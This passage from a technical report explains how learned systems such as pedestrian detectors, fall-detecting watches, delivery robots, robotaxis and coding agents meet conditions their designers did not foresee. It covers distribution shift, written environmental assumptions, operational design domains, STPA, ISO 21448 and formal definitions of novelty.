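# Designing and Testing Learned Systems for Conditions Their Designers Did Not Foresee

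## Why a good test score does not settle how a system behaves in use

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or from practice, rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include the software that finds pedestrians in a driverless car's camera images, the controller that keeps a legged robot upright on rubble, and the language-model agent that works on a company's code for hours after a one-line request. Engineers build such systems where nobody can write down the rules. No one has a complete account of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but anyone with a camera can collect thousands of pictures of pedestrians.

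When developers test a learned system before release, a high score is good evidence of how it will perform on more cases like those in the test. But buyers and regulators usually want to know how the system will perform on a street, in a hospital or on a company's servers, where it will meet some conditions its designers never thought of.

### What a test score measures

Take an image classifier, a model $f$ that assigns a label $y$ to each picture $x$. Its developers collect $n$ labelled pictures and choose a loss function $\ell$, which measures how bad a prediction is. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until the average loss over the examples is small:

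$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Developers care about a model's expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)]$, over all the cases it will handle in use. They cannot compute this, so they use the average loss over their examples instead.

A low average error on the training examples proves little by itself, because a flexible enough model can memorise them. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) gives the example of a cancer detector that has memorised every scan in its training set and is useless on the next patient. Developers therefore split their data into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose between versions, and a test set that they ideally use only once, for the final score.

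It is easy to inflate a test score by accidentally using the test data to build the model. In one demonstration that Kästner reproduces, the data and labels are both random, so no model should beat 50% accuracy. The code selects the columns that look most predictive before it splits off the test set, and that alone raises the reported accuracy to 76%.

Even a test run without mistakes measures only how well a system handles cases from the same source as the test data. If it scores about 95% on 10,000 test pictures, its true accuracy on further pictures from that source is likely to be within about 0.4 percentage points of that score. This calculation assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the cases in training, testing and use are all drawn separately from the same distribution. Developers can meet this assumption for the training and test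 data by shuffling one set of pictures and splitting it in two, but shuffling can't make those pictures resemble what the system will meet in use. A test set ten times as large would only narrow the margin of error around a figure that may not apply there. Many different models can also have the same test score and behave differently on other data, a problem known as underspecification.

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company could easily get samples from sick patients but not from healthy older men, so it asked university students to give blood as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits. It would also have scored well on a held-out test set from the same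 collection, but it would have been of no use in a clinic.

Larger training sets do not seem to have removed the problem. Kästner points out that large language models have trained on so much text that it is hard to imagine what would lie outside their training distribution. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of research on general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour afterwards. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main example, proposes reading any score by asking which claim the measurement supports, and under which conditions and assumptions.

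### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data met in use. The standard classification starts from the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$, which factors in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

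Each kind of shift is a change in one factor while its partner stays put.

In **covariate shift** the inputs $P(X)$ change, and the right answer for any given input does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that trained on daytime images and then works at night. An invented calculation shows the effect. A pedestrian detector is right on 98% of daytime pictures and 70% of night pictures, and nine tenths of the test pictures come from daytime:

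$$0.9\times 98\% + 0.1\times 70\% = 95.2\%$$

The operator then runs the cars mostly on winter evenings, so that six pictures in ten come from the night:

$$0.4\times 98\% + 0.6\times 70\% = 81.2\%$$

The model is the same, and a picture with a pedestrian in it still has a pedestrian in it. Only the mix has changed.

This is a mild case, since developers who had measured the two accuracies separately could have calculated the 81.2% from a timetable. They could also have given the night pictures more weight in training. *Environment and Distribution Shift* derives the correct weight for each example, which is the probability of that input in use divided by its probability in training. The method works only if every input that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in training, because otherwise the weight is infinite. Developers with no night pictures therefore could not use it to correct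 for night conditions.

If 5% of the pictures in use come from a condition absent from the test set, such as wet snow sliding down the lens, and the rest keep the original mix, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 90.4% to 95.4%, depending on how many of the snow pictures the model gets right. The test result cannot narrow this range, and in practice nobody would know the 5% figure either.

**Label shift** is a change in how common each answer is, $P(Y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays the same. This assumption suits cases where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. For example, a model that reads scans might flag 90% of sick patients and wrongly flag 5% of healthy ones. In a test set where half the patients are sick, about 95% of its alarms are correct. For cancer screening, Kästner puts the rate at roughly one patient in 2,000.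 At that rate, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, although the model's error rates for sick and healthy patients have not changed.

**Concept shift** is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the relation between input and answer. For example, when doctors revise the criteria for a mental illness, the same symptoms can get a different diagnosis. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to, because the relation between input and answer is what a model tries to estimate. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme hypothetical case in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same. Without labels, no method could detect the change. The chapter concludes that without any assumption about how use will differ from training, nobody can promise that any classifier will work.

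Researchers agree less on the names of these shifts than on the formulas. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, uses the same three categories. But *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts the arrival of a new class of object as a shift in the inputs, while Hodge and colleagues classify it as label shift. Readers therefore need to check which factor an author means by each term.

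A system that acts follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into what it does. The world can respond differently to the system's actions even when its observations stay the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a change in tyre grip, where the road looks as it did in training but the car takes longer to stop.

### The task and the world around it

A parcel robot receives an instruction to deliver a parcel to the front door of number 14. This instruction is the core of its task specification, which states what the system must achieve and what counts as success. The deployment environment is everything outside the robot that influences whether it succeeds or what effects it has once it is in use, including kerbs, weather, phone signal and people who want to use the pavement.

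The instruction leaves out a good deal:

- whether the parcel must stay upright or dry
- what to do if nobody answers, or if the gate is locked
- whether the robot may cut across a neighbour's garden
- how long it may block a ramp that a wheelchair user needs
- whether there is ice on the steps today
- what the other robots on the street are doing

Some of these are wishes the sender forgot to mention, and a longer instruction would cover them. But the ice is a fact about the world, and the sender may know no more about it than the robot does, so a better specification would solve only part of the problem.

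*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reported that several robots belonging to the company Coco bunched together and blocked a Chicago pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error that made them reroute simultaneously as they left their station. Rerouting is reasonable for one robot, but an instruction about one parcel doesn't cover what happens when nearby robots do the same.

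Language-model agents, which work through a task in a series of actions and see the results as they go, face the same difficulty in software. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an online checkout keeps timing out and a user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

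Liu and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. They then built 64 tasks with five fixed requirements each, all of which could be discovered by reading the project's files or running its code. Eight frontier models attempted every task with a full instruction and with a partial one. Their success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. The scoring was strict, since success meant meeting all five requirements and the partial instructions covered at most two. Still, most failures came from not using the information available in the project. Some agents never opened the record that contained what they needed. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of under-described tasks, found that agents also rarely asked for clarification when the constraints were unclear.

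A person would fill many of these gaps without noticing them. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment but may well still want emergency calls to come through.

### Unforeseen conditions, attacks and faults

When a system fails in use, people tend to say it met something unexpected. "Something unexpected" can mean at least four situations, which need different remedies.

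A condition can be rare and still foreseen. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign that appears in only a handful of training images. The designers know the sign exists, so they can collect more pictures of it or test the system on it separately. They may also deliberately exclude a condition. A car built for Europe may well misread a Chinese traffic sign, which lies outside the car's operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which it is supposed to work.

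An unforeseen condition is one that the designers neither prepared for nor deliberately excluded. *Gathering Requirements*, another chapter of Kästner's textbook, describes a hypothetical smartwatch that detects falls among elderly people. Its developers gathered their data in one network of senior homes. Some customers instead live in their own homes with plush carpets, where a fall produces a different pattern of acceleration. The developers could easily collect more data on carpet falls, but they would first have to realize that carpets matter.

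An attacker chooses an input because it will make the system fail. In an example from the same chapter, a malicious person shakes the watch on its owner's bedside table to set off a false alarm. Past failure rates are a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker who learns of a one-in-a-million weakness can use it every day.

A hardware fault is different again, because part of the system itself has stopped working as built. On 15 January 2026 a Coco delivery robot stalled on railway tracks in Miami. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) reports that it stood there about 15 minutes before a train destroyed it, and that the company blamed a "rare hardware failure". Patronis (2026), a member of the US Congress who wrote to the federal accident investigators about the collision, noted that there were no reported injuries. The robot's environment also mattered, because the fault left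 it on the tracks, and it is fair to ask whether anyone had planned for a breakdown on a level crossing.

The car industry has built these divisions into its standards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) deals with hazards that arise when a system is working but its specification or performance falls short. It excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults covered by another standard, ISO 26262. The software company itemis gives a practical reason for separating faults from performance limits. A second camera of the same type is a sensible precaution against a broken camera, but it does not help against a limit that both cameras share. According to itemis, the standard's central scheme sorts driving scenarios into known and unknown, and into safe and unsafe. A separate clause covers the risk that remains from the unknown and unsafe ones, which ISO calls "unknown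 hazardous scenarios".

The data alone often do not show which of the four has occurred. Hodge and colleagues list a failing camera and fog thicker than anyone had anticipated among the causes of the same covariate shift, and the two can produce much the same blurred picture. Distinguishing them requires knowing the cause and what the designers had considered beforehand.

The rest of this report is about conditions that designers did not foresee, in systems whose parts work as built and which nobody is attacking. The usual advice is to list the hazards and deal with each in turn, but designers cannot list hazards they have not foreseen. They therefore need to know how much of what a system will meet they can anticipate, what they can build in to cope with the rest, and how to test behaviour under conditions that nobody has thought to describe.

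## Writing down what the system assumes about its environment

An environmental assumption is a condition of the world on which a system's success depends, whether or not anyone has stated it. The parcel robot in the previous section depends on safe steps and an unlocked gate. Designers who write their assumptions down can check them and decide in advance who should act if one turns out to be false. Software engineers developed a careful way of doing this for hand-written programs in the 1990s, and much of it also applies to learned systems.

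### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes requirements from specifications, which engineers often confuse. A requirement describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification describes what the machine does at its interface with the world, and mentions only events that the machine can detect or cause. Zave has since written that for requirements "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

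Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins paid. The computer that controls the turnstile gets a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. But no sensor reports that a visitor has gone in, and the computer cannot make anyone pay. The engineer therefore has to rely on two facts about the turnstile: every entry takes a push of its own, and nobody can push a locked barrier. With these facts, it is enough for the software to lock the barrier whenever the pushes have caught up with the coins, provided that it does so before the next visitor pushes:

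$$\#\text{entries}\;\le\;\#\text{pushes}\;\le\;\#\text{coins}$$

The left-hand inequality describes only the mechanism. If a teenager vaults the barrier, the inequality becomes false even though the software has no bug.

Jackson and Zave describe facts and wishes separately, so that nobody mistakes a wish for something an engineer has checked. They also leave out what they do not know. The turnstile might break, jam or carry on as normal if it received two lock signals in a row, so their description covers only the case where lock and unlock signals alternate.

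*Gathering Requirements* puts the general argument into symbols:

$$\text{ASM}\wedge\text{SPEC}\models\text{REQ}\qquad\qquad \text{IMPL}\models\text{SPEC}$$

ASM stands for the assumptions, SPEC for the specification, REQ for the requirement and IMPL for the program as built. The sign $\models$ ("entails") means that the right side is true in every possible situation where the left side is true.

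The fall-detecting smartwatch from the previous section shows how this works for a learned system. The requirement is that a wearer who falls and needs help gets it. Under the specification, a model outputs "fall detected" when the sensor readings resemble the falls in its training data, and a controller calls an emergency number 30 seconds later unless the wearer has pressed "I'm fine". The specification meets the requirement only if several other things are true:

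- The watch is on its owner's wrist, and its sensors register the movement correctly.
- Falls in use produce readings like those of the falls in the training data.
- People press "I'm fine" only when they need no help.
- The call gets through and gives the right location.
- Somebody comes.

Suppose that only the assumption about the button is false. Some people, embarrassed about falling, press "I'm fine" while still on the floor. The model detects the fall, the controller cancels the call as specified, and nobody comes. The requirement fails even though the specification and all the other assumptions hold. This one case proves that the remaining premises do not entail the requirement.

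Testing the program against its specification would never reveal this problem, because the program does what the specification describes. If the developers count each press of the button as a false alarm, they will also train the next version of the model on real falls labeled "no fall". *Gathering Requirements* suggests separate buttons for "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now". That would give cleaner labels, but an injured and embarrassed person could still press the wrong one. The designers might have to settle for a weaker requirement, such as getting help to everyone who falls and accepts it.

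### How learning hides assumptions in data

In a hand-written program, a reviewer can at least find the assumptions. *Gathering Requirements* describes the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software blocked the thrust reversers, which help a plane brake, unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet and windy runway, the wheels aquaplaned and one landing gear carried too little weight, so the software treated the plane as airborne for several seconds after touchdown. The assumption about what counts as being on the ground was wrong, but it was written as two thresholds, and anyone who read them could have asked about a wet runway.

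A learned detector contains no such numbers for a reviewer to question. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* that designers express much of what they assume about the world through their choice of training data, often without noticing. Koopman and Widen (2024) give an example from driving in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. If the training pictures include too few people in yellow clothes, the system might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

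The specification of a learned part is also vaguer than it looks. The watch's model should report a fall when the readings are "similar" to falls in the training data, but nobody has written down which similarities count. Training determines this, so what looks like the specification also contains some of the assumptions about the environment.

Heyn and colleagues propose recovering some of these assumptions by drawing a causal diagram before anyone collects data. They tried this in three workshops with two Siemens engineers, on a learned system that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The engineers knew that a broken fan blade makes a motor vibrate and can also reduce its cooling, but that a mechanical fault can cause vibration without any cooling fault. The group therefore required the training data to include mechanical faults of this kind, since otherwise the model could learn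 to treat vibration as a sign of poor cooling. The diagram also implied that vibration and room temperature should be statistically independent. A monitor could check this during use and raise an alarm if the two became correlated.

Heyn and colleagues describe a proposal and one demonstration, but they did not measure whether the resulting model coped better with new conditions. They also say that engineers have no good way to tell when such a diagram is complete enough. A cause the engineers didn't think of will be missing from both the diagram and the data.

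### Defining where the system may operate

Engineers of driverless cars have several methods for finding assumptions, and an invented robotaxi service that wants to add freeway trips to its city routes can serve to compare them. The company would probably begin by writing down its operational design domain. The standard ISO 34503 groups the conditions in such a domain into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). The company might write:

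> The system is designed to drive on mapped freeways in the metropolitan area at up to 65 mph, day or night, in dry weather or light rain, and outside active work zones.

Once the company has excluded work zones in writing, it has to decide who or what will keep the cars out of them. In older safety work, a human operator was usually responsible for keeping a system within its limits. Koopman and Widen mention the pilot, who is supposed to avoid flying in extreme weather. A driverless car has no such operator, so the car itself must be able to refuse a trip that would leave its domain, and to respond acceptably when a sudden downpour puts it outside the domain mid-trip.

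The definition is much less helpful about dangers inside the domain. A ladder in the middle lane on a dry afternoon doesn't violate any of the listed conditions, and a driver coming the wrong way doesn't either. The definition also doesn't explain how the car should detect a work zone.

### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses that the designers want to prevent. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, which commands each controller can give and what feedback it gets. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The following table applies these to the robotaxi's command to stop.

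| How the command can be unsafe | Stopping on a freeway |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when it is needed | The car passes a closure sign and drives into a section where people are working |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The car stops in a live lane for a drifting plastic bag, and a lorry hits it from behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes only at the cones, after it has passed the last exit |
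| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car moves off before anyone has checked on a person it has hit |

Koopman and Widen describe a precedent for the last row, in which a robotaxi braked hard but still struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, its software lost track of the pedestrian, and it then pulled over to the side of the road with the person underneath.

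In the final step, the analysts ask what could lead to each unsafe command. The car might pass the closure sign because the detector missed it, because the map was a day old, or because the road authority brought the work forward without telling anyone. Each of these involves a false assumption about the car's surroundings or the information it gets, and can happen without any part breaking. Finding such assumptions is the main thing STPA adds to the operational design domain.

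The analysts still have to think of the dangerous situations themselves. The method prompts them to ask when it would be unsafe to keep driving in a lane, but they need to know already that police sometimes reverse one side of a freeway to evacuate a city before a hurricane. The method also does not estimate how often anything in the table will happen.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, introduced in the previous section, covers cars that work as built but still fall short. It calls such a shortfall a "functional insufficiency" and the outside condition that exposes it a "triggering condition". Developers look for combinations of the two. For the robotaxi, the insufficiency might be a detector that does poorly on partly hidden signs, and the triggering condition might be a parked lorry that hides part of the closure sign.

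*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers the standard's four areas of driving scenarios as follows. The examples are for the robotaxi.

- **Area 1, known and not hazardous:** the car follows a marked lane in dry weather.
- **Area 2, known and hazardous:** a lorry hides part of the closure sign.
- **Area 3, unknown and hazardous:** nobody can give an example in advance. One robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had tracked the front half and ignored the rear half. Before the crash, that scenario presumably belonged here.
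- **Area 4, unknown and not hazardous:** the car meets an odd-looking trailer that nobody had considered, and handles it correctly.

Developers try to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. Road tests, simulations and reports from cars in use can turn an unknown scenario into a known one. Developers can then improve the car, restrict where it drives or hand control to someone else, who for a robotaxi would have to be a remote operator.

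Developers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO's examples are a driver who stops paying attention while supervising an automated car and a driver who wrongly thinks the automation is on. A robotaxi has no driver, but the standard also covers misuse by other road users. The company could reasonably expect some passengers to open a door on the hard shoulder, and some motorists to cut in sharply because they trust the robotaxi to brake. Deliberately altering how the system operates does not count as foreseeable misuse.

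ISO 21448 therefore covers sensor limits, human behaviour and experience after release, which an operational design domain leaves out. Its four areas do not show how much is left in area 3, which has to be estimated statistically. Knowing about a scenario also does not make it safe. Planned, signposted closures are among the most foreseeable road hazards, but Waymo robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix six times on two days in April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway trips in May and was restarting them by late July.

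### When the boundary is hard to draw

Some conditions can move outside the domain gradually. The invented company allows light rain, but rain has no clear line between light and heavy, and a car may be in trouble before anyone would call the rain heavy. Flooding raises the same problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop for a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross.

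The company could replace the words "light rain" with a relation between speed, grip and visibility. A car travelling at speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, needs a stopping distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the reaction time is half a second. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), the car needs about 85 metres to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 6 m/s², and about 120 metres on a wet one, where it can brake at 4 m/s². If rain also cuts the distance at which its sensors reliably detect a stopped vehicle to 90 metres, the car has to slow to about 56 mph. The edge of the domain is now a speed limit that falls as conditions get worse, so the car can slow down gradually as the rain gets heavier.

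This works only if the car can measure the quantities in the formula. It may have no good measure of grip until it brakes, and black ice can look like a wet road. In Jackson and Zave's terms, "stay off icy roads" is then a requirement but not a specification, because it mentions something the machine cannot detect. The engineers need a substitute, just as the turnstile's designers counted pushes because they could not count entries. They might have the car treat any wet road below 3°C as icy, which adds the assumption that ice does not form in other conditions. They could also get the information from elsewhere, such as road sensors or a road authority's list of closures. ISO 21448 includes information from maps and infrastructure in the safety analysis for this reason.

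A boundary is harder to handle when nobody has thought to describe it. Koopman and Widen give the example of yellow tape around an emergency scene. A car's software might correctly classify the tape as flimsy plastic that poses no danger in a collision, and drive through it. Methods for detecting that a system has left its domain can help in some of these cases, but they also have limits.

A general-purpose language model has no natural domain, such as "mapped freeways in light rain", for its developer to write down, because it accepts any text and the developer does not know what the next user will want. Each user brings a new requirement and assumptions that nobody has checked. For example, the user in the previous section who asked for a module to retry payments wrongly assumed that a timed-out payment had failed.

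A business that uses the model for one purpose can write a domain for it, such as answering refund questions from customers in two countries. But customers can type anything, so the domain describes the inputs the business has prepared for more accurately than the inputs the model will receive. With agents, it is often easier to list permitted actions than permitted situations. A coding agent that can read a company's payment logs but cannot release code or move money will face unforeseen situations as often as one that can, but it will do less damage in them. The list still rests on the assumption that nothing the agent is allowed to change feeds directly into the live system.

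### Is a list of hazards worth having?

Koopman and Widen object to the idea that a car is safe once its makers have dealt with every hazard on a list. ISO 21448 allows for unknown scenarios, but they read it as still relying on developers to find enough of them before release. This may be impossible if hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a large share of the risk comes from many kinds of event that are each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a car meets each of them once in ten million miles. The car then meets some hazard about every thousand miles, and finding and fixing a hundred kinds removes 1% of the problem.

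A list of hazards for a single vehicle easily leaves out some harms. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of which obstructed emergency crews. A car that stops because its software cannot resolve a situation may avoid a crash but block a fire engine. In another case, a line of robotaxis came to a standstill after a concert elsewhere overloaded the phone network.

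Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints throughout a system's life, and no longer limiting the safety argument to a given environment. One possible constraint is that a robotaxi must leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. This rule works even when nobody foresaw why the fire engine would be there. But somebody had to think of fire engines, so a list of constraints can be incomplete too.

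Their demand that safety hold "regardless of the real-world environment" is also too strong if taken literally. Without any assumptions, the specification alone would have to entail the requirement in every possible situation, and no driving software could achieve that. The demand is more plausible if it means that a second, weaker requirement must hold outside the domain. For example, the robotaxi might have to stop without hitting anyone or blocking the road. This would still depend on working brakes and somewhere to stop, but it would require far fewer assumptions than an ordinary trip.

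Lists are still useful, and Koopman and Widen keep hazard analysis in their definition of safety engineering. When an assumption is written down, someone can be made responsible for it. For the freeway ramp, the road authority publishes closures, the map team loads them within the hour, the perception team ensures the car recognises the standard signs, and the operations team suspends freeway trips if the closure data stop arriving. If a car enters a closed ramp anyway, investigators can find out which of these failed. If none did, they know that the list is missing an assumption and roughly where the gap is.

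A list can also make it harder to call an accident unforeseeable. The company whose robotaxi dragged the pedestrian tried to present it as a freak accident. A rule against moving after a collision until someone has located the injured person would have covered the case. To write that rule, the designers only had to consider that the car might hit somebody. They didn't have to predict that another vehicle would throw a person into its path, which perhaps nobody could have been expected to do.

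The danger is that a company will treat its list of assumptions as complete. Koopman and Widen warn that firms that mainly want to comply with a standard have a strong incentive to interpret its definitions in whatever way costs them least.

### What standards and law require

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped to write, makes more allowance than ISO 21448 for what developers have missed. The developer must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard has long lists of prompts about unusual conditions in the operational design domain, and it covers the vehicle's total risk as well as individual hazards. It also requires developers to keep measuring safety after release, because their estimate at launch may be badly wrong.

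ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It treats data sets as needing their own safety requirements and safety analysis. This directly addresses the problem of assumptions hidden in data, because a reviewer can check a data set against a requirement for pictures of road workers in yellow.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers robustness, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, but does not specify a range of environments. Other articles come closer to requiring written assumptions. Article 10 requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what their data measure and represent, and to take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Article 13 requires them to tell users about known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect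 the system's accuracy or robustness. Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

These articles would not apply directly to the robotaxi, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle approval legislation. But the Act requires the Commission to take the same requirements into account when it adds rules on AI safety components to that legislation.

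## What makes a condition novel

A novel condition is one that breaks an assumption built into a system or held by its designers. The idea comes largely from SAIL-ON, a programme run from 2019 to 2023 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's subject as novelty that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in an agent's model of the world. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the designer's assumptions.

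A novel condition does not always cause a failure. If the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner assume that floors are dry, a wet floor breaks their assumption, but the robot may still clean it.

Researchers have tried to define novelty more formally, some by what has changed in the environment and others by how a situation compares with what an agent has experienced.

### Novelty as a change in the environment

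Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an environment by its setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change them and the constraints on what can happen. Novelty is a change in any of these. For an underwater vehicle, a current might reverse (setting), a new predator species might appear (structure), a chemical reaction might start to degrade the batteries (process), or lifting an object might take more strength than before (constraint).

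Langley did not propose a formal language for such changes. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, supply one. They represent an environment as a pair $(d,g)$. The domain $d$ lists the kinds of object and the actions, events and processes that can change them. The scenario generator $g$ draws a starting situation at random and contains the calculation that scores performance. A transformation $t$ turns one environment into another, and a novelty is a sequence of transformations:

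$$(d',g')=t_n(\dots t_1(t_0(d,g)))$$

The examples use cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright on top of it. One transformation of the domain gives each agent a budget that each push reduces. One transformation of the generator doubles the starting speed of some blocks that share the track with the cart.

On this account, a novelty is the difference between two environments, and it exists whether or not any agent has encountered it. Testers can therefore give the same novelty to several agents and compare the results. But the language does not describe what an agent can observe, so it cannot express a robot losing its GPS signal.

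### Novelty relative to experience

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, start from the agent's history. Let $E_t$ be all the states of the world that the agent has experienced up to time $t$, whether or not it remembers them. A function $D$ measures how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of the task, and $\delta$ is the largest dissimilarity that still counts as "the same". A new state $w^*$ is a **world novelty** if

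$$\min_{w\in E_t} D(w,w^*)>\delta$$

In words, even the closest match in the agent's experience is too different. An **observation novelty** meets the same condition when $D$ compares the agent's sensor readings. An **agent novelty** is an observation that the agent cannot match to anything it knows. Something can be novel in one of these senses but not another. If a classifier confidently labels a new kind of animal "dog", the animal is a world novelty but not an agent novelty. Conversely, a transmission glitch can make a familiar scene look new to the agent.

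Boult and colleagues measure separately how much a novelty matters. The regret of an action $a$ in state $w$ is the loss it causes minus the loss from the best available action $a^*$:

$$R(w,a)=\ell(w,a)-\ell(w,a^*)$$

In a cart-pole experiment, an agent chose each push by simulating its effect, but it could not update the physical constants in its simulation. When the experimenters changed gravity or the length of the pole, the agent's predictions were wrong, yet over a wide range it balanced the pole as well as before. Its success did not depend on its built-in assumption about gravity, even though that assumption was now false. A steady sideways force did reduce its performance, and a stronger force reduced it more.

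Anyone applying the definition has to choose $D$ and $\delta$, and each choice gives a different theory of what is novel. Boult and colleagues accept that any task has infinitely many such theories. They also warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task, since a novel state may affect the task in unpredictable ways.

The two accounts can disagree about a single event. Suppose a family installs a glass door. For Molineaux and colleagues, the house has undergone one transformation, the same for every robot in it. For Boult and colleagues, the door is novel to a robot that has encountered only wooden doors, but familiar to one that used to clean an office with glass doors. Self-checkout machines, an example from *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), were likewise novel to the shoppers who first used them, but hardly to the engineers who built them.

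Molineaux and colleagues point out that if novelty depends on an agent's experience, nobody can strictly compare two agents on the same novelty unless their histories are identical. Boult and colleagues reply in effect that any theory that generates novelties from a stock of worlds and transformations is incomplete, because everything it can generate forms a closed world. The missing GPS signal is a small example of what such a stock leaves out. But their own definition avoids this problem only by leaving $D$ open, so it can be used to classify a surprise after it happens but doesn't help anyone produce one for a test.

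### The SAIL-ON list

The SAIL-ON researchers also sorted novelties by the part of the world that changes. The chess examples below come from Holder and colleagues, who give the final version of the list.

| Level | What is new | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns |
| 2. Agents | Others who pursue goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
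| 3. Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one's own |
| 6. Environment | Features that belong to no particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
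| 7. Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| 8. Events | Changes that nobody directly chose | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Published lists of the novelty levels differ. Langley reports nine kinds in the programme's first presentation in 2019, including "representations", "capabilities" and "context", which later lists drop as separate levels. Doctor and colleagues call level 6 "rules", meaning constraints on everything in the world, while Molineaux, Gamage and Holder and their colleagues call it "environments" or "environment". A general rise in temperature fits "environment" better than "rules". The programme defines goal novelty mainly in terms of other agents' goals, while the formal test by Molineaux and colleagues covers any change to how performance is scored. The chess example changes how everyone wins, so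 it fits the formal test more easily.

The programme called this list a "hierarchy", but Molineaux and colleagues say that the name is historical and that they expect no ranking among the levels. Scheirer, in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, asks whether such a hierarchy has any theoretical basis. The early programme description had tentatively ranked its nine kinds, and Langley hypothesised from this ranking that agents would recover more easily from changes to objects than from changes to processes. Holder and colleagues report that by the end of the programme there was still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that agents able to characterise a novelty did not adapt to it significantly better. The list is useful as a checklist for test writers, who might otherwise change only the objects, but it is much weaker as a theory of what makes a change hard.

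### Rarity, distribution shift and mere difference

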